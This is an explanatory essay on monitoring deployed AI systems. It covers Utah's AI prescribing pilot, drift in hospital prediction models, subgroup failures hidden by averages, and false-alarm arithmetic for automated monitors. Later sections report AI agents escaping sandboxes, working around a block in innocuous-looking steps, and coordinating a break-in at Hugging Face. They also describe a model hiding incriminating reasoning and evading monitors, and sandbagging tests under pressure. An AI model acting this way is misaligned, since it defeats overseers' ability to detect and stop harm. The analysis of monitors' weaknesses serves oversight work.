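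The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians thought this appropriate in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest. Unnecessary referrals are the safer error, and the state's AI office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments using information the AI had gathered. Like the refund clerk, a reviewer who sees the system's recommendation along with its notes may also be anchored by it. Agreement between the AI and physicians also doesn't measure patients' health outcomes. The state has since begun an independent review. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the office had received no reports of serious safety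 incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

After seven months the trial was still in its first phase, so it has tested the AI with a physician reviewing its decisions before they take effect, but hasn't yet tested sampling. Fierce Healthcare says 10% of cases will be checked in the second phase, but the contract calls for a review of every case. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

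#### The objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately. The board, which had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

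The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the program was already operating at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision, and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate safety before each later phase. Physician review is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was objecting to software that authorises refills by itself, which the later phases are meant to allow.

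Both sides agree that somebody should ask about side effects and interactions, but they disagree about whether it is enough for software to ask. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a fair trial would compare the AI with ordinary renewals rather than with a careful consultation. The physicians in phase one see only what the AI has collected, so how often they agree with it can't settle whether its questions are enough.

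Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported the suspension. It warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous", that little independent evidence supported the system, and that doctors under pressure may approve the AI's recommendations without checking them. If doctors are doing that, keeping the trial in its first phase protects patients less than it seems to. Utah could find out by planting wrong renewals in the queue, as the refund shop can with fake claims. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, asking it to press for strong safeguards.

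### Moving from one stage to the next

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't specify what score counts as safe. Utah's later agreements are better because they include pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce set them for Legion, a second company that renews prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes those for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels. The patient numbers for Nolla come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

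| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark | None in the contract | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

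A pass mark makes the decision to move to the next stage less arbitrary, but a small sample still limits what passing can show. Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 4%. Nolla's app has hard stops, where it must send an unsuitable patient to a physician. If ten of the first 100 patients are unsuitable and the app stops all ten, its true miss rate could still be up to about 26%, because only those ten patients tested the hard stops. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it wouldn't be for blood thinners.

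A change to the system also weakens the evidence from earlier stages. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whom TechTarget cites, warns of "scope creep", where a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now passes to physicians. This might help patients who are waiting for their medicine. But the physicians' agreement rate was measured on the more cautious version, which passed the additional cases to physicians because they were too doubtful. Doctronic should have to restart the count for those cases, even if it keeps its record on the rest.

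The refund shop could write these rules into its own plan. A clerk would approve every refund until 3,000 in a row were clean, and the auditor would then read 5% a day and keep a cumulative sum. If the alarm went off, the clerk would go back to approving every refund until the shop found the cause. The Doctronic contract, by contrast, sets no error rate that would send the system back to the previous phase. Utah can change or cancel the trial at any time, but officials would have to decide how many mistakes are too many after the mistakes had happened.

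## What should be measured, and what do averages hide?

The auditor's samples and charts count errors, so they depend on someone recognising an error. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing a system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. The refund shop might count three things as failures: refunding a customer who kept the goods, refusing a valid claim, and revealing someone's personal data. It needs a signal of each failure early enough to act on it.

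Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditor can tell from them what happened. For example, an auditor can't tell from the agent's log that a customer has kept a lamp, because the evidence is in the warehouse.

The shop has six kinds of signal to choose from.

| Signal | What it catches | How late | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes, such as whether the goods came back | Wrong payments | Weeks, if customers have weeks to return goods | Says nothing about valid claims the agent refused |
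| Changes in inputs, such as new products or wording | Cases unlike those the agent has handled before | Same day | Most changes are harmless, and the agent can fail without one |
| Changes in outputs, such as the share of claims paid | Large mistakes in one direction | Hours | Opposite mistakes cancel out, and a busy January looks like a fault |
| Overrides and complaints | Decisions that staff or customers dispute | Hours to weeks | Few customers complain about money they shouldn't have received |
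| Near misses, such as payments the daily cap blocked | Faults that another safeguard stopped | Same day, if someone reports them | Fewer reports may only mean less reporting |
| Results by subgroup | Failures that affect a few customers | Later than the overall figure, because small groups supply few cases | Small groups vary a lot by chance |

Hospitals are a good place to see how well these signals work, because they use a lot of prediction software and eventually learn what happened to many of their patients. Researchers there study drift, a change in a system's inputs or performance after deployment. Drift is common but not inevitable. One study found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets from several fields, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against assuming that 91% of pathology tools will get worse.

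### An accuracy figure that didn't move

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which patients will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the algorithm's scores for more than five million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients. They counted the top 10% of scores as high-risk.

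By their counts, the algorithm was right about 89.87% of patients in both the first year and the last, but the share of patients it flagged as high-risk who did die or go into hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Accuracy hid this decline because most veterans were not flagged and did not die or go into hospital, and each of them counts as a correct prediction. An algorithm that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in the last year.

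The outputs didn't show a problem either. The score ranks patients against one another, so about 10% are classed as high-risk every year, even if patients' health changes overall. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and last years, while the share of patients who died or went into hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

The fall in deaths and hospital stays explains most of the change. They became about a fifth rarer, mainly during the pandemic, and the share of correct flags also fell by about a fifth. The algorithm still flagged almost half the patients who went on to die or enter hospital, much as before. Whatever the cause, a nurse working through the list makes more calls to people who didn't need one. But given this cause, the VA might do better to flag fewer patients than to rebuild the formula.

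Kolla and colleagues also looked at the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, a measure adapted from one the VA uses. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who received a visit, the proportion whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%.

The study appeared in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes it measured. It shows that the records contained evidence of drift, but a hospital needs to find such evidence much sooner.

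### Warnings before the outcome

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, looked for earlier signals in the records of four systems at one large healthcare organisation, covering 18 to 24 months after each went into use. The systems predicted transfers to intensive care, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), diagnoses in specialist clinics, and bad outcomes after a scan. All four got worse even though nobody changed the models.

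A common measure of such systems is the AUROC, the chance that the system predicts a higher risk for a patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The intensive-care system's AUROC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that.

Its calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match the actual frequencies, declined sooner. One measure of this, a slope that should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, went from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If it doubled every patient's predicted risk, their order would stay the same, but many more would cross the threshold for calling a doctor.

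Checking calibration requires outcomes, which took one to three days to arrive for intensive-care transfers, up to two weeks for sepsis and up to eight weeks for diagnoses. The amount of missing input data and the delay in receiving the data could be measured as soon as the software ran, and both tended to be worse when calibration was worse. Changes in the patients' demographics showed no clear association with calibration. Neither did the rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, which Kopanitsa could check for two of the systems.

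The result for overrides fits experience with coding agents, where a high approval rate alone couldn't show whether users were reading what they approved. But the study covers only four anonymous systems, and Kopanitsa excluded retrained ones, so it provides little evidence about models that a hospital maintains. Missing data also increased and calibration worsened over the same months, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

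Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test in mid-2023. Someone still had to find out whether the shift mattered. It did little harm because the test had little weight in the model.

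Checking inputs one at a time may not show why an algorithm's performance drifted. In the VA algorithm, 19 inputs shifted, and Kolla and colleagues think that inputs with little individual influence had a large combined influence. But when they rebuilt the algorithm without the inputs they suspected, its performance drifted just as much. An alarm on those inputs would have alerted the VA to a change without identifying the cause.

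*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes how researchers have tried monitoring medical scans, the model's predictions or both. Some plot the results on the cumulative sum charts that the refund auditor could use for errors. These methods can detect a new scanner before anyone knows whether the diagnoses are wrong. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that indirect signals may miss the drift that matters to patients, and that direct signals need verified outcomes, which a hospital may not have.

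Near misses can also give early warning, but only if someone reviews the reports. The FAA didn't regularly review its data on the Washington helicopter route. In medicine, staff may not realise that software contributed to a mistake. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association wants the system for reporting harm from medical devices to better capture AI-specific faults, such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients.

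### Outcomes that nobody sees

An auditor will never see some outcomes, however long they wait. Suppose a bank's software approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 760 of them repay. The bank knows that 95% of its approvals were sound, but it never learns whether the 200 people it refused would have repaid. The share of all 1,000 decisions that the software got right could be anywhere from 76%, if all 200 would have repaid, to 96%, if none would have.

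The bank could narrow that range by lending to a few randomly chosen refused applicants and accepting some losses. The refund shop can check its refusals more cheaply. The evidence about a refused claim usually still exists, so a clerk can decide a random sample of refused claims again without seeing the agent's decision.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers before meeting the definition of sepsis, the correct alert is counted as a false alarm. A model trained on that record learns to rate similar patients as low risk.

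Doctors' actions can also cause the opposite error, making the software look better than it is. This happened with a sepsis model from Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model independently at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic revised the model the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, re-examined the original version. When they left out scores produced after doctors had begun to treat or test for sepsis, the model ranked patients about as well as chance. It had apparently been relying on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

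Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, can create a feedback loop. Imagine two districts with the same amount of drug dealing, where police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. The software sends every patrol to the first district, and the police record ten more offences there each week. After ten weeks the count is 160 to 40. The records seem to confirm the prediction because no police were in the second district to record offences. Lum and Isaac simulated this in 2016 with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The software mostly chose areas that already had many recorded offences, although survey data suggested drug use was much more widespread.

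A police department can't correct this with more of the same records. It needs evidence that doesn't depend on where the software sends officers, such as a survey of residents or a few patrols assigned at random.

### Two percent of the customers

Averages can hide a failure even when every outcome is known. Suppose 2% of the refund shop's customers write in Portuguese, and an update makes the agent worse at reading their messages. Its accuracy for them falls from 98% to 70%, while everyone else's stays at 98%. Overall accuracy is now

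0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 70% = 97.44%

This is a fall of only 0.56 points. The shop makes 40 decisions a day about these customers, and the number it gets wrong rises from about one to 12. Mistakes across all customers rise from 40 a day to about 51. An auditor who reads 100 random cases a day would find 2.6 errors on average instead of two, a difference that is easy to put down to chance.

If the same update raises accuracy for everyone else from 98% to 98.6%, overall accuracy rises slightly, to 98.03%, and the manager could reasonably conclude that the system has improved.

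The auditor can find the problem by reading 20 Portuguese cases each day, which takes an hour and should turn up about six errors instead of fewer than one. But the auditor has to think to check that group. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, one participant described a model that performed well for one group of patients and then failed when tried on others.

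Checking every possible group, however, makes false alarms likely. If the shop tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. It makes sense to choose the most important groups beforehand and to treat an alarm as a reason to read more cases. Some groups are also hard to check because the shop doesn't record who belongs to them. It can tell which language a customer writes in, but probably not whether they have a disability. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) says that verified outcomes are scarce, which makes a decline in one subgroup harder to detect.

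### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. It encourages monitoring after release but has so far offered little detail on how to detect drift. A study cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

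In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI medical devices throughout their use. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's central advice, that "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, behind the agency's main priorities. Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, has said she still plans to issue it, according to MedTech Dive.

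The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, and then make them without a new application. The final guidance for AI devices is dated August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). These plans deal with changes to the software, but the VA's algorithm drifted while its formula stayed the same.

Later in 2025 the FDA asked for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists six topics, one of which is what should trigger a response and what that response should be. Utah's contract with Doctronic sets no error rate that would trigger a response.

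In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several possible forms of monitoring: repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model, and how manufacturers, hospitals and others should share the monitoring.

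Its boldest question is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. One argument for this is that no test before release can cover everything people might type into a chatbot. But patients would bear the risk until monitoring revealed a fault. A diagnostic system like Kopanitsa's, where confirming an outcome can take eight weeks, could give many patients wrong answers before the first error was confirmed. The exchange seems safer for devices whose mistakes are discovered quickly and do little lasting harm.

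None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments so far.

Meanwhile, Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* explains that the agency has relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. This approach relies on clinicians to catch errors one at a time. The approval experiments with coding agents give reason to doubt that clinicians will. Even a careful doctor can't see drift in a single recommendation.

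### What only totals or only single cases show

Suppose the refund agent refuses 12% of claims from one district and 6% from another. It gives an unclear photo as a reason for each refusal, and a clerk who read any one of them would probably agree with it. The difference appears only when someone compares the districts. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to longer-term oversight, which looks at many decisions together.

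The gap alone doesn't prove bias, because customers in the first district might send more invalid claims. The auditor has to compare the share of valid claims that the agent refused in each district. That requires knowing which refused claims were valid, so the shop again needs a clerk to decide a sample of the refused claims from scratch.

Reading individual cases reveals information that totals hide. If the agent wrongly pays 20 claims and wrongly refuses 20 of the same size, the day's total payout is still correct. A case file can also show that the agent reached the right answer for a bad reason. For example, it might refuse a fraudulent claim because of its spelling, and spelling will eventually count against an honest customer too. Subgroup figures can show that the agent is failing about 12 Portuguese-speaking customers a day, but someone has to open the cases to find out who they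 are.

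## Can software do the watching?

The refund auditor reads 100 of the day's 2,000 decisions because each takes three minutes. A second language model could read all 2,000, along with the customers' messages and the order records, and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Unlike Mackworth's participants, it wouldn't tire after half an hour. But it would make its own mistakes, and somebody would still have to act on what it found.

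### From log to investigator

An automated monitor starts with a log of what the agent does. For the refund agent, the log contains each message it reads, each order it looks up and each payment it makes. The monitor first applies fixed rules to the log because they take little computing power and are predictable. One rule might flag a second refund on the same order, and another might flag an email that contains a different customer's address.

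Rules catch only problems that someone anticipated, so a classifier (a program trained to sort examples into categories) or a second AI model scores the agent's actions for other signs of trouble. Actions that score above a chosen threshold go into a queue, where people decide whether each alarm is real, what caused it, and whether to stop the agent.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, helps guard its own servers by using language models to sort its security records. The models separate real signals from everyday noise, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July the company discovered a break-in because several of those signals fitted together.

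Some monitors check an action before it takes effect. In the "auto-review" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. Software does the approving there instead of a person, as it does in the Claude Code check that blocked 89% of Anthropic's planted commands. A monitor that reads the log afterwards can't prevent the first bad action, but it can shorten the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a failure and when the supervisor learns of it.

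### Why single actions aren't enough

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access and saw behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it left its sandbox and posted them on a public website. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check blocked the first attempt, the model worked around it in steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to check what a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

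An agent can also do badly over a whole run without doing anything forbidden. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for a month. The model repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. A monitor that checked only one discount might classify it as good customer service.

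Sometimes a monitor needs more than one agent's complete record. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Because the agents had divided up the work, a monitor would have had to compare many agents' records to see the whole plan.

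A person who spent ten seconds on each of those messages and files would need more than 190 hours. Wijk and his colleagues used a classifier to sort them by purpose, but it was so unreliable at telling two of the categories apart that the researchers merged the two.

### A thousand alarms for nine failures

Suppose the refund shop's monitor catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 0.1% of correct ones. When the agent makes 40 mistakes a day, the monitor raises about 38 alarms, and 36 of them are real. Once the provider cuts the mistakes to two a day, about half the alarms are false, even though the monitor's error rates haven't changed.

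This problem is much harder for a large AI company. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and it uses a monitor with the same error rates.

Real alarms: 0.9 × 10 = 9

False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

The monitor therefore raises about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than one in 100 is real. If each takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs 84 hours of work a day, or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about nine in every million harmless actions, instead of 1,000.

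This is the base-rate problem. When harm is rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor seldom misjudges a harmless action, because there are so many harmless actions. The investigators then learn that alarms are usually false, which is how the Washington controllers may have become desensitised to their conflict alert.

The company could add a second, slower check that examines only the 1,009 flagged actions. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 58 alarms would remain, about eight of them real. Or the monitor could rank its alarms by risk, and people could read only the top 100. If the ranking is good, those might include seven of the nine real ones, whereas 100 picked at random would include about one.

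| Arrangement | Alarms people read each day | Real ones among them | Harmful actions missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, every alarm read | 1,009 | 9 | 1 | 84 hours |
| Second check on the flagged actions | About 58 | About 8 | About 2 | About 5 hours |
| Ranked alarms, top 100 read | 100 | 7 | 3 | About 8 hours |

Adding a second check and ranking by risk both save most of the labour, but they miss more harm. The second check can't catch actions the first monitor didn't flag. Ranking depends on what the company counts as risk. If it counts only money, an email that reveals a customer's address will rank below a $90 refund.

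Judging whole sessions can also reduce the number of alarms. If the million actions make up 10,000 sessions, with the 10 harmful actions in different ones, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 19 alarms a day. But a long session contains more that might look odd. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, it would raise about 109 alarms a day, and each would take longer to investigate.

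The company cannot tell from any of these arrangements how many harmful actions it is missing. In the first arrangement, one harmful action is among the roughly 999,000 that raised no alarm, and a random sample of 1,000 has about a one in 1,000 chance of including it. The practical way to measure the catch rate is to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor flags, as the shop can do with its clerks.

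### What developers report

After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm is false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones.

OpenAI judged everything the new safeguards missed to be low in severity. In one of these cases, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. That was luck, so it isn't evidence that the safeguards are reliable. The model may also behave differently in a replay, so the test gives only a rough idea of the catch rate.

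The July post doesn't say how many alarms the monitor raised or how many were false, so nobody outside OpenAI can do the arithmetic above for the company's own agents. The post does say the monitor's first version was deliberately cautious and that OpenAI has been tuning it to interrupt people less.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, says the company now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model can use tools, at "significant compute cost". For internal use, OpenAI monitors full sessions of Astra and similar models, including their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A monitor can sometimes find a bad plan in this text before the agent carries it out.

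#### Less incriminating reasoning

The same overview says this text has become less reliable as evidence. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's fuller safety document, which calls the decline "substantial".

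*Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the same document, reports that OpenAI tested Astra both with and without pressure to evade monitoring. Under pressure, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that the testers had asked for. These results don't show how often Astra would do either without being told to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text.

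OpenAI also ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour there. OpenAI's other evaluations also found Astra less likely to break security restrictions, so better behaviour probably explains at least part of the drop. Still, a drop in flags is weak evidence of safety when the monitored model has become harder to read.

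Several OpenAI researchers had reason to expect this, having co-written a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that some safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent its design sets, because other companies may develop the design further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Commercial pressure makes the problem hard for one company to solve, because a rival can adopt a more efficient and less readable design.

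#### An outside assessment

Most of this evidence comes from the company that built both the agents and the monitors. The *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is broader. It covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR reports having access to the companies' most capable internal models and raw chains of thought.

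In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. METR didn't claim to have found one. Four months later, though, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together on an attack that the company didn't know about.

### Nine days to trace an attack

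OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows detection delay in unusual detail. The company was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had turned off some of the safeguards in the customer versions. The agents got out of the test environment and searched for help with their tasks. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

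| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on an internal server and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which they had taken over | Responders found the takeover, shut the server down and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
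| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI's report mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and the investigation led to Hugging Face |

The earlier alerts reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) matter more than the missing one. The June alert worked, and the responders connected it to the hacking test and to the agents' improvised message board, but they let the test continue. They may have seen nothing unusual in the alert, because a security alarm during a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation. In July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't appreciate what the message board meant. Better software alone wouldn't have fixed either problem.

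Hugging Face found the break-in, which began on a Saturday, within about five days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. After finding the break-in, the company had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used a model it could run on its own computers. A company that plans to investigate with AI should find out beforehand whether its chosen model will do this work.

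At that point neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose model was behind the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it got in touch again about stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

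OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible nine days after the break-in began and twelve days after the agents got back onto the internet. The company might have taken longer to find out, because the alert that started the investigation was about a separate attack on its own systems.

The response also took time. The alert came just after noon GMT on 19 July. Within three hours, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Responders were deleting the agents' administrator accounts early on 20 July, at least half a day after the alert. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more copy on 29 July.

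#### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on staff using coding agents, so the first fix needed was better coverage of research tests.

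Under the new procedure, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. In June, the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Pausing unless a serious alarm is shown to be false is probably the most useful change in the report, although the times are targets and OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets them.

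Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake

Suppose the refund shop's monitor uses the same language model as the refund agent. On the Tuesday when the agent starts to misread the new line in the returns policy, the monitor may misread it in the same way. It would then approve every bad refund, and the manager would see no alarms that day.

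The value of a second monitor depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with those of the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% get past both, and the company pays for a second monitor that catches nothing extra. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both.

Defenders of using similar models can reply that judging a decision is a different task from making it. The monitor has instructions to look for trouble, and it can see records that the agent never opened. OpenAI's evidence partly supports them. When OpenAI ran its auto-review system on records of the Hugging Face attack, the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. One model can evidently recognise gross misconduct by another, at least when it isn't under pressure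 to cooperate. But breaking into another company's servers looks wrong to almost any reviewer, while a refund based on a misread policy is easier to miss.

AI supervision had more mixed results with Anthropic's vending machine. For a second trial, the company used improved models and better oversight tools, including another AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But the CEO didn't prevent losses when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system at its headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues don't separate the effect of the CEO from that of the better models, so it is unclear from the trials whether the two agents shared a weakness.

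A different developer's model might make different mistakes, but two models that learned from similar text could still share some. Independent evidence protects better against shared mistakes. For example, the warehouse record shows whether the lamp came back, regardless of how either model interprets the policy. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about security and now recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

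### What is left for people

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests that overseeing agents is becoming less about giving commands and more about allocating attention. For the refund shop, this means software opens all 2,000 cases and the auditor decides how to spend five hours a day. The auditor could spend most of that time on cases that raised alarms, but also needs to read some that raised none, without seeing the monitor's verdict, and to plant bad refunds that resemble mistakes the agent might make.

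The manager still has to write down what counts as a mistake, because otherwise there is no agreed standard for a second model to apply when it checks the agent's work. Someone also has to check that the monitor covers everywhere the agent runs, including tests and temporary copies.

The manager also has to decide, before the first alarm, who may stop payments and what happens if that person doesn't answer. OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends a test when the staff it pages don't respond. The shop could likewise pause refunds automatically when nobody answers an alarm about personal data, since a ten-minute pause does less harm than a leaked address list.

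## Can a supervisor act in time, and for how many systems at once?

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it before the damage becomes permanent. On the Tuesday when the refund agent misreads the returns policy, the supervisor presses stop 40 minutes after the trouble starts. Suppose 25 of those minutes pass before the hourly total looks wrong. The supervisor then spends ten minutes opening cases to find the pattern, four getting the manager's agreement, and one stopping the payments and checking that they have stopped. To prevent a harm, these steps have to fit into the time available:

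detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to harm

Time to harm is the time from the start of the failure to irreversible damage. Forty minutes is fast enough if the shop can recall a payment for up to five days, but far too slow if the agent is emailing customers' addresses to strangers.

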